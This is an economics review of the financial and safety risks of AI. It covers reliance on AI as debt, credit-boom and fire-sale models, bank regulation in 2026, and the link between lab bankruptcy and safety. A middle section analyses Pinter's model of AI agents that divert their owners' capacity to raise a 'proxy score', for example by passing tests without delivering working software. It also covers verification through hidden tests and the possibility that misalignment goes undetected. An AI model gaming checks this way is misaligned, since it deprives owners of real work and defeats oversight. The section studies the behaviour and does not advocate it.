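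As long as AI works, the debt does no visible harm. When AI fails, people lose output in proportion to their debt. Many people use the same systems, so their losses come at the same time. Each period without a failure also makes people less worried. If they first estimate the risk of failure at 30 per cent and lower that estimate by a tenth after each such period, it falls to about 10 per cent after ten periods. Meanwhile they rely more on AI, so the true risk rises. This resembles the economist Hyman Minsky's account of how calm periods encourage dangerous borrowing.

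The comparison holds for the shared risk. Each user ignores that their reliance on AI makes a general failure more likely and leaves fewer people able to catch errors. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that would rise with leverage during quiet periods, much as some bank rules tighten during a credit boom.

The comparison with collateral is much weaker. Meng calls skill collateral because skilled people get more out of AI, but the model has no lender, asset price or borrowing limit. Nobody has to sell skills in a crisis, and one person's loss of skill doesn't reduce what another can borrow. The harm is therefore technological rather than pecuniary, and the results of Lorenzoni or of Dávila and Korinek don't apply. Meng's cycle also depends on people misjudging the risk, whereas Lorenzoni's borrowers know exactly how likely a bust is.

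Meng's tax includes a charge for an "arms race", in which heavy use of AI raises the output that employers expect from everyone. But in the model's equilibrium, everyone produces exactly the expected amount and nobody is penalized for falling short, so the case for this charge is unclear.

The evidence for lasting harm is also thin. Meng cites a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants using AI did worse on problems beyond the AI's abilities. This is evidence that people trust AI too much on a given task, but not that their skills decline over the years. Meng leaves open how large the effect is.

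### Where the comparison with credit booms fails

A fire sale moves equipment to people who value it less, but the equipment still exists. In the earlier example, buyers gained half of what the selling firms lost. When a disaster kills people or permanently destroys infrastructure, no buyer makes an offsetting gain.

Permanent damage also makes learning from mistakes less useful. In Choi and colleagues' model, part of the value of an early release is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and avoid further losses. They note that this part of the value falls to zero if the firm cannot withdraw the system.

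Lenders and regulators can watch chip prices and bond yields for signs of financial trouble. The risk of a global disaster has no comparable price, because a contract that pays out after one is worth little if the insurer would not survive it. Insurers can price smaller accidents, such as data breaches, because they expect to survive them and pay the claims.

A central bank can lend to solvent firms once a financial crisis has begun, and a government can compensate people who lose money. Policymakers can therefore choose whether to act before or after a credit boom leads to a crisis. They largely lack that choice for the worst AI accidents, because neither lending nor compensation can undo an irreversible disaster, though they still have it for accidents that people can repair.

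### Could a bust make AI less safe?

Financial trouble could still affect safety, because a firm close to bankruptcy has less to lose. Suppose a laboratory owes $50 billion and must choose between testing its next model properly and releasing it early. Compared with testing, an early release has a 60 per cent chance of adding $15 billion to the value of the laboratory's assets and a 40 per cent chance of causing an accident that reduces that value by $35 billion. On average, releasing early loses $5 billion.

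| | Assets worth $80 billion | Assets worth $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' expected value if the firm tests | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Shareholders' expected value if it releases early | $27 billion | $21 billion |
| Lenders' expected value if it tests | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Lenders' expected value if it releases early | $48 billion | $44 billion |

Shareholders prefer to test when the assets are worth $80 billion, but prefer the early release when they are worth $70 billion, because lenders would then bear more of the loss from an accident. If other firms' forced sales caused that fall in value, a pecuniary externality would have made a technological one more likely. Limits on borrowing would then have a safety benefit that the credit-boom models leave out.

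Evidence from other industries supports the link between finances and safety. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates at US companies rose with debt and after falls in cash flow. But the people injured were the companies' own workers, not outsiders. A factory that cuts its safety budget also usually keeps producing, while an AI laboratory short of money may have to train fewer and smaller models, which could reduce the danger.

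Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results suggest that a loss of resources would delay AGI whether few or many firms were competing. It would make AGI less safe when it arrived if there were few firms, but safer if there were many. The outcome also depends on how laboratories raise money, since one that has sold shares instead of borrowing has no lenders to share the losses from a gamble.

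## Can market prices restrain AI systems that pursue the wrong goals?

Prices can affect the risk of AI accidents even when no firm has debt. Pinter models AI agents that may divert their owners' computing capacity. The model includes both a pecuniary externality, which works through wages, and a technological one, the risk of a common loss, so their sizes can be compared.

### How an agent divides its capacity

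Pinter's running example is a software company. The owner wants good software at low cost. The AI agent values the company's profit too, but also values a "proxy score", an apparent achievement such as passing a performance test without delivering the intended software. Events happen in this order:

1. The owner installs an amount of capacity, A.
2. The agent puts a units into useful work and diverts the other b units to the task that raises its proxy score.
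3. The owner hires staff, who work alongside the useful capacity.
4. A common loss may destroy part of every firm's output.

The owner knows the agent's objective but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

J = m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit before any loss, and m is the fraction of that profit the firm can expect to keep. ψ is the weight on the proxy score. Because of the logarithm, each further unit of diversion adds less to the score, and b₀ sets how quickly the gains shrink.

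The probability of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is total diversion by all agents and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If a loss leaves a fraction ρ of output, then m = 1 − q + ρq. For example, if X is 0.343, ξ is 0.2 and half of output survives a loss, the probability of a loss is 6.6 per cent and firms can expect to keep 96.7 per cent of their profit.

This formula applies when diversion causes incidents at a steady rate and a single incident can disable a system that many firms share. Pinter cites Tully and colleagues, who detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals right after one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

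### How wages restrain diversion

An agent stops diverting when one more unit of useful work would add as much to expected profit as one more unit of diversion would add to the proxy score. Anything that makes useful work more profitable therefore reduces diversion.

When agents everywhere divert more capacity, less useful capacity is left for staff to work with, so firms want fewer staff. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until firms employ them all. Lower wages then make the remaining useful capacity more profitable.

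In several of Pinter's examples, 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.4 per cent, and 1 per cent more useful capacity raises it by 0.2 per cent. If one agent halves its useful work, the profit from another unit of useful work in its firm rises by 59 per cent, because useful capacity has become scarcer. If every agent does the same, wages also fall by 13 per cent, and the profit from another unit rises by 74 per cent.

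An agent may therefore have the wrong goal without acting on it. If ψ is small enough, even the first unit of diversion costs more in profit than it adds to the score. But wages can restrain only agents that value profit as well as their score. Pinter suggests that agents might value profit because revenue pays for their computing budget.

### Why several outcomes are possible

The risk of a common loss weakens this restraint. When agents divert more, a loss becomes more likely and firms expect to keep less of their profit. The proxy score does not shrink in the same way, since an agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. Useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so agents divert still more.

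Expectations can then confirm themselves. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, three levels of diversion are possible. At each level, agents divert exactly as much as they expected:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms can expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2% |
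| Output before any loss, relative to no diversion | 99% | 92% | 66% |

The middle level, 35 per cent, is unstable. If agents expected slightly more diversion than that, they would divert more than they had expected, and as they repeatedly revised their expectations, diversion would rise to 87 per cent. If they expected slightly less, it would fall to 3 per cent. People are best off at the lowest level.

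The weight on the proxy score, ψ, is 0.023 in this example. If it rose above about 0.027, only the highest level of diversion would remain. A modest increase in how much agents value the proxy score could therefore greatly increase diversion.

This danger requires a severe risk. Pinter proves that only one outcome is possible if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1

where γ is the percentage by which 1 per cent more useful capacity raises output. The left side is 1.7 in the example above, but would be only 0.03 if diversion were as dangerous as in the earlier calculation with a 6.6 per cent probability of loss. The feedback also disappears if a common loss reduces the proxy reward by the same proportion as profit.

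### Why firms install too much

Pinter next lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner anticipates what its own agent will do with the extra capacity, but takes wages and the probability of a common loss as given. The benchmark is a constrained planner, who chooses how much capacity firms install but cannot control the agents either. Private and social returns differ for three reasons:

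- **The price wedge.** When all firms install more, they compete for the same staff and wages rise. Useful work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The higher wages themselves only move income from owners to workers, and the social cost comes from the extra diversion.
- **The incentive wedge.** Agents divert some of the new capacity, which makes a common loss more likely. Firms expect to keep less profit, which gives agents less reason to do useful work and lowers output.
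- **The direct-risk wedge.** The extra diversion also makes it more likely that everyone loses part of their income.

The price wedge is a pecuniary externality, but it involves no forced sale or borrowing limit. It works like Greenwald and Stiglitz's insurance example, in which a price affects behaviour that the insurer cannot control. Pinter relates it to a kind of incentive constraint that Dávila and Korinek also discuss. The other two wedges come from a technological externality, the risk that one firm's agent creates for everyone else.

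In Pinter's main example, firms install 1.00 units of capacity and agents divert 34 per cent of it. A common loss has a probability of 6.6 per cent and would destroy half of output. The model's formulas give these returns on one more unit of capacity, in units of welfare:

| | Return |
|---|---|
| What the owner expects, equal to the cost of installing the unit | 0.200 |
| Price wedge | −0.012 |
| Incentive wedge | −0.003 |
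| Direct-risk wedge | −0.044 |
| Return to society | 0.141 |

Welfare is highest at a capacity of about 0.86, but firms install 1.00, roughly 16 per cent more than the planner would. In this example, direct accident risk accounts for three-quarters of the gap at 1.00, and the price wedge, which works through wages, accounts for only a fifth.

The gain from correcting the excess is small. Cutting AI capacity from 1.00 to 0.86 would lower the probability of a common loss from 6.6 to 5.7 per cent, and would be worth about as much as a 0.2 per cent rise in consumption. Pinter chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate how much AI capacity firms should build.

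The price wedge also depends on when firms hire. In the basic model, an agent with more capacity expects its firm to hire more staff, which would make useful work more profitable. A single firm can do this, but the total number of workers is fixed, so when all firms try to hire more, wages rise instead and the agents do less useful work than their owners expected.

If a firm commits to a number of staff before the agent acts, the agent takes that number as given. The owner's forecast for one firm then matches what happens when all firms expand, and the price wedge disappears. At a capacity of 1.00, the owner would expect a return of 0.188 rather than 0.200. Both risk wedges remain, because no owner counts the danger to other firms. The case for restraint in this one-sector model therefore rests mainly on accident risk, and holds even if wages cause no distortion.

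### When one sector has too little AI

The effect of prices can reverse when there is more than one sector. Pinter considers a final product that combines software with consumer devices, where companies in both sectors can use AI agents. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work in software then becomes more profitable, so software agents divert less.

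In the numerical example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25 per cent. An extra unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units, because diversion falls more in software than it rises in devices. Society would therefore gain if firms installed more AI capacity in devices. An extra unit of software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units, and firms install too much software capacity.

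The price wedge accounts for about 94 per cent of the gain from more device capacity. The gain would be almost as large if diversion caused no common loss.

Pinter then introduces a capacity charge, a tax that firms pay on each unit of AI capacity they install. The government returns the revenue to households. The first four rows of the table give the effect per unit of charge when the charge is very small. The last row gives the effect of a charge equal to 10 per cent of the average cost of installing one more unit.

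| | Charge on software only | Charge on devices only | Same charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |
| Welfare effect of the 10% charge, as a change in consumption | +0.078% | −0.032% | +0.047% |

A charge on devices lowers welfare because it discourages the investment that restrains software agents. A common charge on both software and devices still raises welfare, since the benefit of less software capacity exceeds the harm from less device capacity. But the gain is very small. At the 10 per cent rate, the common charge lowers the probability of a common loss from 2.07 to 2.00 per cent.

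Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of weights on the two sectors' proxy scores. A small common charge raised welfare in all 27, and more device capacity raised it in 25. In 11 of those 25, the added capacity also increased total diversion, but the extra useful production outweighed the added risk.

The case for more device capacity is more fragile than it looks from those counts, because it depends on device agents running out of worthwhile diversion almost immediately. In the main example, the reward for further diversion halves after an agent has diverted 0.0001 units. If it halves only after 0.01 units, the gain from more device capacity nearly disappears, and at 0.03 units it becomes a loss.

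The two products must also be hard to substitute for each other. With Pinter's numbers, the benefit to software disappears if a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of software makes buyers cut their relative purchases of it by 3.5 per cent or more. Higher wages then discourage useful work in software more than the higher software price encourages it.

Reducing total diversion doesn't always reduce danger. If a unit of diversion in software is only a tenth as dangerous as one in devices, more device capacity reduces total diversion but slightly increases the probability of a common loss. A regulator who wanted a different charge for each sector would need to know how dangerous diversion is in each one and how capacity affects it. Pinter notes that setting such rates would require precise calibration of the model, which nobody has done.

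### Paying to check the agents

Owners may be able to weaken an agent's reason to divert. For instance, a software company could use hidden tests so that an agent gets no credit for code that only appears to work. Pinter adds spending on this kind of verification to the model, and that spending lowers ψ.

Verification reduces diversion, but firms do not necessarily buy too little verification. When they all verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and partly offsets the reduction in diversion. If diversion caused no common loss, firms would verify too much. When there is a common risk, they verify too little only if the reduction in that risk outweighs the effect on wages.

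Shifting money from capacity to verification has a clearer effect. In Pinter's example, firms install about 1.20 units of capacity, and agents divert 37 per cent of it despite the checks. If every firm spends slightly more on verification and cuts capacity just enough to keep its total spending the same, better checks keep the amount of useful work almost unchanged, so nearly all of the cut comes out of diverted capacity. This lowers the probability of a common loss without reducing output.

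No owner acting alone has a reason to move money from capacity to verification. An owner who maximizes profit already divides spending so that the last dollar spent on each earns the same profit, so moving a little money between them barely changes profit. Most of the benefit of lower risk goes to other firms.

The result also holds in the two-sector model, even for a sector with too little capacity. It holds under changes to the shape of the proxy reward and to how easily buyers can substitute one product for another. This makes it more reliable than the case for expanding device capacity, but it applies only to small shifts and does not show how much firms should spend.

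It also assumes that verification works. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that people may be unable to specify an AI agent's objectives fully in human terms or to verify them from outside. Misalignment could then go undetected. Money for checks would do little good, and might do harm if it made owners confident enough to install more capacity.

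### Parameter values from language models

To gauge realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models (versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini) to assess an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model gave three assessments. The questions covered how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 per cent, and how much income would survive it.

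Pinter ran the one-sector model on the twelve central assessments. The model had a single outcome in every case. Across the cases, agents diverted between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the probability of a common loss was between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The common risk raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. In one case, diversion rose from 2 per cent to 2.011 per cent.

The language models also described 36 scenarios, two of which implied probabilities of loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter found that a combination of values within the ranges given in one response could support three outcomes, with diversion of 0, 8.5 or 28 per cent. No language model had proposed that combination.

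These answers are very weak evidence about real AI agents. Low diversion is mostly an input to the exercise, because it came from the language models' answers. The answers also used different definitions of diversion, with some covering rigged tests inside one firm and others covering actions that affect shared systems. Pinter could not confirm exactly which model versions produced them. The models' predictions of how similar systems would behave may also be unreliable.

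The exercise is mainly useful as a test of the model, and it shows that high diversion becomes self-fulfilling only under assumptions well outside the central answers. When Pinter varied two assumptions that the questions had not covered, each of the twelve assessments still gave a single outcome. Checking whether the answers are close to the truth would require data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

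### How far do the assumptions hold?

Pinter's agents keep the same goals whatever happens. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies populations of agents that divide their output between humans and their own expansion. Agents that give more to humans have less left for expansion, which creates evolutionary pressure against alignment. If the same pressure gradually raised the weight agents put on the proxy score, market prices could restrain them for a time and then stop. In the example with three levels of diversion, an 18 per cent increase in that weight is enough to remove the lowest level.

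The model also assumes that agents forecast profits perfectly. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), language-model agents running firms in a simulated online market undercut each other until prices fell below cost and many firms went bankrupt. Seeing more of their competitors' prices could make the outcome worse. Further training on market data corrected the problem. The experiment concerns how agents set prices rather than how they divide capacity, but it is a reason to doubt that they will respond to market signals as the model assumes.

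Diversion can fall when AI replaces staff instead of working alongside them, even though lower wages may restrain agents less. When Pinter reduces the share of tasks that require labour from 65 to 55 per cent, wages fall by 11 per cent. Diversion also drops, from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, because useful work pays better when AI can do more of the tasks. This comparison keeps capacity fixed, and the improvement could disappear if automation led firms to install more.

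The assumption that every agent is tiny may fail if many firms rely on the same AI provider. Pinter considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. It takes into account that diversion lowers its clients' wage bills, which is a reason to divert more, but also puts all their profits at risk, which is a reason to divert less. With the numbers from the investment example, Pinter's formula implies that the controller would divert about 43 per cent of capacity, compared with 34 per cent for independent agents. If diversion were much more dangerous, the controller would divert less than independent agents would.

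The model leaves out competition between AI providers, and such competition could improve matters. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) finds in simulations that users can do better when they choose among several AI models with different flaws, provided that some mix of the models' goals comes close to what the users want. Firms that could switch providers would be able to discipline their agents in a way that the owners in Pinter's model cannot. But switching would not reduce the risk from a weakness that all the AI models shared.

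Pinter's model also has no race between laboratories. Its firms use AI to make other products, and none of them builds capacity to take customers from a rival. A contest for market share would give them another reason to invest, so the excess could be larger than in the example. A laboratory hurrying to beat its rivals might also release agents that put more weight on the proxy score. Pinter treats that weight as fixed, except for the effect of what owners spend on verification.

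Finally, people in the model always recover from a common loss. In a version with many periods, a loss of 20 per cent of income reduces what households invest, and AI capacity falls by 20 per cent in the next period. Useful capacity is then scarcer, so agents divert 7.5 per cent of it instead of 10 per cent, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. As households rebuild capacity, diversion and risk rise again. Market prices could not provide this correction after a disaster that permanently ended production.

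## Which advance controls on borrowing would the models justify?

In the earlier fire-sale example, firms owed 0.75 and a bust had a one-in-ten chance. A tax based on the expected gap between the social and private cost of debt at that level of borrowing, about 1.7 cents per dollar borrowed, would be too high, because firms would respond by borrowing less and the gap shrinks quickly as debt falls.

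### Recomputing the tax

Let one unit in the example be $100 billion, so the firms owe $75 billion. Suppose each dollar they borrow is worth 3.3 cents to them after interest. An extra dollar of debt costs its borrower 33 cents in a bust, or 3.3 cents on average, so the firms stop borrowing at $75 billion. A planner would stop at $64 billion, where the expected cost to society of an extra dollar of debt reaches 3.3 cents.

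| | No tax | Tax of 1.7 cents | Tax of 0.8 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $75 billion | $49 billion | $64 billion |
| Price of equipment in a bust, compared with 1 normally | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Expected gap per dollar at that level of debt | 1.7 cents | 0.3 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Benefit of the borrowing | $2.50 billion | $1.63 billion | $2.13 billion |
| Expected loss from forced sales | $1.25 billion | $0.41 billion | $0.80 billion |
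| Net benefit to society | $1.25 billion | $1.22 billion | $1.33 billion |

The 1.7-cent tax reduces debt so much that society ends up slightly worse off than with no tax. If the regulator then recalculated the gap at the new debt level of $49 billion, it would get 0.3 cents and set the tax too low. The right tax is 0.8 cents, because the gap is also 0.8 cents at the level of debt firms choose under that tax.

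Firms in this example respond very strongly to the tax because every dollar of debt is worth the same to them. If they valued some loans much more than others, debt would fall less and the right tax would be closer to 1.7 cents. The estimate also depends on the chance of a bust, which nobody knows for AI. At a debt of $75 billion, the gap is 0.8 cents if that chance is 5 per cent and 3.3 cents if it is 20 per cent.

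The rate should also vary between borrowers. A specialised cloud firm whose loans fall due during a slump adds a lot to forced sales, while one that raised the same money by selling shares adds nothing. The gap may be close to zero for a few hyperscalers that account for their own effect on prices.

A tax on loans alone would encourage firms to sign leases instead. But if a developer borrows $8 billion against a hyperscaler's lease, taxing both the loan and the lease would count the same rent twice. A regulator could avoid this by taxing the developer's loan, and taxing the lease only if nobody has borrowed against it.

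### Whom would each rule bind?

Regulators more often restrict lenders than tax borrowers. Most AI borrowers are not banks, so bank rules affect them only when they borrow from a bank, directly or through a fund. Hyperscalers can sell bonds to investors instead. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

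| Rule | Who has to comply | Borrowing that could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements, including buffers that rise in booms | Banks | Bonds, and loans from private credit funds |
| Limits on exposure to connected borrowers | Banks, and insurers if the rule covers them | Loans spread across many lenders |
| Minimum haircuts on chip-backed loans | Every lender, if the rule applies to the loan itself | Unsecured bonds and leases |
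| Limits on private credit funds' own debt | The funds | Loans from funds that use only their investors' money |
| Disclosure of leases, guarantees and circular deals | AI firms and their suppliers | All of it, since disclosure limits nothing directly |

A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors' money does. Suppose a regulator raises the requirement by 2 percentage points, and shareholders expect a return 5 points higher than the bank pays on deposits. The bank then needs $2 million more from shareholders for a $100 million loan, which costs it an extra $100,000 a year. If it passes this on, the borrower's interest rate rises by 0.1 points. The 0.8-cent tax, spread over a four-year loan, would add about 0.2 points. The higher requirement would therefore discourage AI borrowing only a little, and its main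 benefit would be to help the bank survive if the borrower failed.

Exposure limits instead cap how much one lender can lose. International rules already limit a bank's exposure to a single borrower, or a group of connected ones, to 25 per cent of its core capital. A bank with $100 billion of core capital could still lend $20 billion each to a laboratory, a cloud firm, a data-centre developer and a construction contractor, if it treated them as separate borrowers. One cut in AI spending could hurt all four, and the BIS notes that such contractors have comparatively weak balance sheets. A limit on total lending to the AI industry would cover all four loans, but someone would have to decide which companies belong to it.

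A haircut is the part of an asset's value that a lender will not lend against. In the earlier example of a chip-backed loan, the cloud firm borrowed $210 million against chips worth $300 million, a haircut of 30 per cent. A minimum haircut of 50 per cent would reduce the loan to $150 million:

| | 30% haircut | 50% haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Loan per $30,000 chip | $21,000 | $15,000 |
| Still owed after two years | $11,500 | $8,200 |
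| Lender's loss if the chip then sells for $5,600 | $5,900 | $2,600 |

This rule directly reduces the debt that could force a sale. But it should apply only once, when the lender makes the loan. If the borrower had to restore a 50 per cent haircut every time chip prices fell, it might have to sell chips to do so. The rule would then create the link between prices and credit that causes a collateral externality.

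Rules for private credit would cover more of the lending to weaker AI firms. The BIS reports that direct lending funds, the main type of private credit fund, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15 per cent of their portfolios. A fund that has borrowed from banks, or whose investors can withdraw their money quickly, may have to sell loans in a bust. Limits on its debt and on withdrawals would reduce this risk. A fund with long-term money from its investors is less likely to need these limits.

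Disclosure alone cannot correct a pecuniary externality. In Lorenzoni's model, firms borrow too much even though everyone knows the risks. But a regulator needs the disclosed information to set any other control. The BIS warns that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once and that data-centre leases contain exit clauses. If two lenders each advance $18,000 against the same $30,000 chip, each may think its loan is safe. With a shared register of pledged chips, they could see that the loans total $36,000, more than the chip is worth.

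### What regulators did in 2026

In its June report, the BIS recommended that countries finish applying Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis, and resist calls for broad deregulation. It said policy might also need to do more to counter strong risk appetite and growing opacity. It wanted comparable rules for comparable risks outside banking, and suggested tighter liquidity rules for funds that let investors withdraw money and more detailed reporting of private credit. It also suggested minimum haircuts for securities financing (short-term borrowing against assets such as bonds). Applying minimum haircuts to chip-backed loans would go further than the BIS suggested.

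The ECB gave a similar policy message in November, calling for preserving banks' resilience and for a system-wide view in the rules for other financial firms. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that protections against system-wide risk are less developed for these other firms. Since the ECB also considers banks' direct exposure to AI modest, raising bank capital alone would leave much of the risk it describes unaddressed.

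The Fed concentrated on measuring the problem. Its November report had a section on data-centre debt, which the previous five editions did not. Lichtenberg reports that Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from a growth boom to an AI disappointment. These steps do not restrict borrowing, but they could help the Fed design limits later.

The Bank of England warned about AI debt while planning to relax some rules for banks. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The same day, its Financial Policy Committee planned to lower the minimum capital that banks must hold but kept its 13 per cent benchmark for major banks, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The committee had already cut that benchmark from 14 per cent in December 2025. BBC's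 *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported that this cut would take effect in 2027 and that the committee expected it to make lending to households and businesses easier.

The committee kept a separate buffer, which it can raise in booms and release in a crisis, at 2 per cent, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). In December 2025 the Bank had also announced a stress test of private markets, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). Lower bank minimums need not make AI finance much riskier if most of the danger lies outside banks, though banks lend to private credit funds and could still suffer losses in an AI bust.

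### Good booms and bad booms

Limits on borrowing can also stop a boom that would have ended well. In *Credit Booms, Financial Crises and Macroprudential Policy*, Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino (2019) report that in industrialised countries since 1869, the chance of a financial crisis in the next year was 4.9 per cent after two years of above-average credit growth, compared with 2.8 per cent otherwise. Crises were more likely after credit booms, but most booms did not lead to one.

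In their model, a boom develops as follows:

1. News arrives that capital may soon become much more productive. This happens about once every twelve and a half years.
2. Bankers are almost certain that the improvement will come, although the true chance is 50 per cent.
3. Banks increase their assets by about 25 per cent, mostly with borrowed money. Output rises by nearly 1 per cent.
4. If the improvement comes, higher returns make the banks safer. If it doesn't, their debts leave them vulnerable to a panic.
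5. In a panic, depositors refuse to renew their loans to the banks. The banks sell assets cheaply to households, who manage them less well, and output drops.

The regulator can require banks to fund a minimum share of their assets with shareholders' money. The best simple rule sets this share at 12 per cent, compared with the roughly 10 per cent that banks hold in normal times without regulation. The regulator drops the requirement when the banks' combined net worth falls below a threshold. The table compares this rule with one that stays in force throughout a crisis.

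| | No regulation | Requirement that the regulator drops in bad times | Requirement that stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a panic each quarter | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Average output, compared with no regulation | | +0.1% | Almost −1% |
| Welfare, as a change in consumption | | +0.25% | About −0.75% |

Both rules reduce the frequency of panics from about once in 28 years to once in 62. But a fixed requirement also prevents banks from borrowing to buy cheap assets after a crisis, so they take longer to recover. A good rule for AI lenders would therefore need to loosen in a bust, because a fixed one could do more harm than the risk it was meant to reduce.

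Even the better rule lowers output by 0.6 per cent in quarters without a crisis, and the economy does worse with the rule whenever a boom would have ended without a panic. The rule also lowers the chance of a panic by 0.5 percentage points a quarter. By a rough calculation that counts only output, the rule is worthwhile if a panic would reduce output by more than 30 per cent of a year's total (1.2 quarters of output), equivalent to a 10 per cent fall lasting three years.

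The cost could be higher for AI because an AI boom pays for new data centres and research, whereas a boom in this model only gives banks more of a fixed supply of capital to manage. If restraining the AI boom lowered output by 2 per cent, a panic would have to cost a full year's output to justify the rule. Part of the rule's benefit comes from correcting bankers' excessive optimism rather than a pecuniary externality, so a regulator who was just as optimistic about AI might set the requirement too low.

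### How a borrowing limit can backfire

A limit can also discourage the wrong investments. *Asset Price Booms and Macroeconomic Policy* (Allen, Barlevy and Gale, 2020) studies lenders who cannot tell which borrowers will use a loan for production and which will gamble on a risky asset. Gamblers keep the profits if the asset does well and leave the lender with the loss if it doesn't, so they borrow too much and pay too much for risky assets.

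A limit on debt can make this worse. If it mainly stops safe producers from borrowing, demand for credit falls and interest rates drop. More money is then available for gambling, which can push asset prices and debt up further. Announcing a future limit also does harm in this model, but a central bank can help by promising higher interest rates if the boom continues.

The lesson for AI is that borrowing limits should depend on how risky the loans are. Suppose a hyperscaler has firmly committed to pay one developer rent for 15 years, while another developer is building in the hope of finding a tenant. A rule that let both borrow only half the cost of construction might stop the safer project, which relied on a large, cheap loan. It might barely affect the riskier one if lenders had already refused to finance more than half of it. A stricter limit for buildings without tenants would target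 the risk better.

Allen and colleagues also find that a boom can be inefficient even if assets are not overpriced. Regulators could therefore act without first deciding whether AI shares are in a bubble, but they would need evidence that borrowers are shifting losses to lenders who cannot judge the risk. Circular deals and hard-to-trace guarantees make this easier but do not prove it is happening.

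### Lending after the crash

A central bank could instead wait for a bust and then lend to firms that would otherwise have to sell equipment. In the example with $75 billion of debt, suppose it lends the firms $11 billion. They then have to raise only $64 billion from sales, and the price is 0.80 rather than 0.75. The price would be the same if they had borrowed $11 billion less at the start.

Cutting debt in advance costs the firms 3.3 cents for each dollar they can no longer borrow, whether or not a bust follows. The rescue happens only one time in ten, so it is cheaper if less than 33 cents of each dollar lent is wasted, for example through loans that firms never repay, and if firms do not borrow more because they expect to be rescued.

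Firms that expected the rescue would probably borrow more, because a higher price in a bust makes debt less costly to each of them. In this example, they would borrow another $11 billion, and the price would fall back to 0.75. They would benefit from the extra credit, but the forced sales would be as large as before.

In *Macroprudential Regulation versus Mopping Up after the Crash* (2020), Jeanne and Korinek examine how governments should combine advance limits on borrowing with lending in a crisis. Crisis lending reduces the need for limits, and could replace them if it cost nothing and did not favour particular borrowers. If help goes to the firms that took the most risk, limits are needed to offset the encouragement to take risks. When lenders can easily avoid the limits, a government should commit to a less generous rescue. This last case is important for AI because so much of its debt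 comes from lenders other than banks.

Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole explain in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) why such a commitment is hard to keep. Suppose a central bank can help every indebted firm by cutting interest rates, at a cost of $5 billion to the rest of the economy. The cut saves $1 billion for each firm in trouble, so the bank does nothing if three firms are in trouble but cuts rates if eight are. Firms therefore have a reason to take large risks together, because a firm that takes one alone has to bear the consequences but can expect help if everyone else has taken the same risk.

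In November 2025, a political dispute arose over possible government support for AI firms. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips, but soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, because if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres.

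Sacks's argument is convincing for the failure of one laboratory, but weaker for a slump in AI demand that hurts most laboratories, cloud firms and developers together, which is when Farhi and Tirole would expect a government to rescue them. Lenders who doubt the government's promise not to rescue AI firms may charge those firms too little for risk. Limiting debt in advance would make a rescue less tempting and the promise easier to believe.

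### How well have such rules worked?

Most evidence on macroprudential rules comes from banks and mortgages. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020) combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, the rules had a statistically significant effect on credit, though it varied considerably between instruments. Their effects on house prices were weaker and less certain. Tightening a rule had a stronger effect than loosening it, and economic activity fell in the short run.

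These results show that regulators can slow lending, but they provide less evidence on whether regulators can prevent crises, which are too rare to study in the same way. The weaker effect of loosening is also a reason for caution about the Gertler model, where most of the advantage over a fixed rule comes from dropping the requirement in time. Banks may be reluctant to lend in a bust even after a regulator allows them to.

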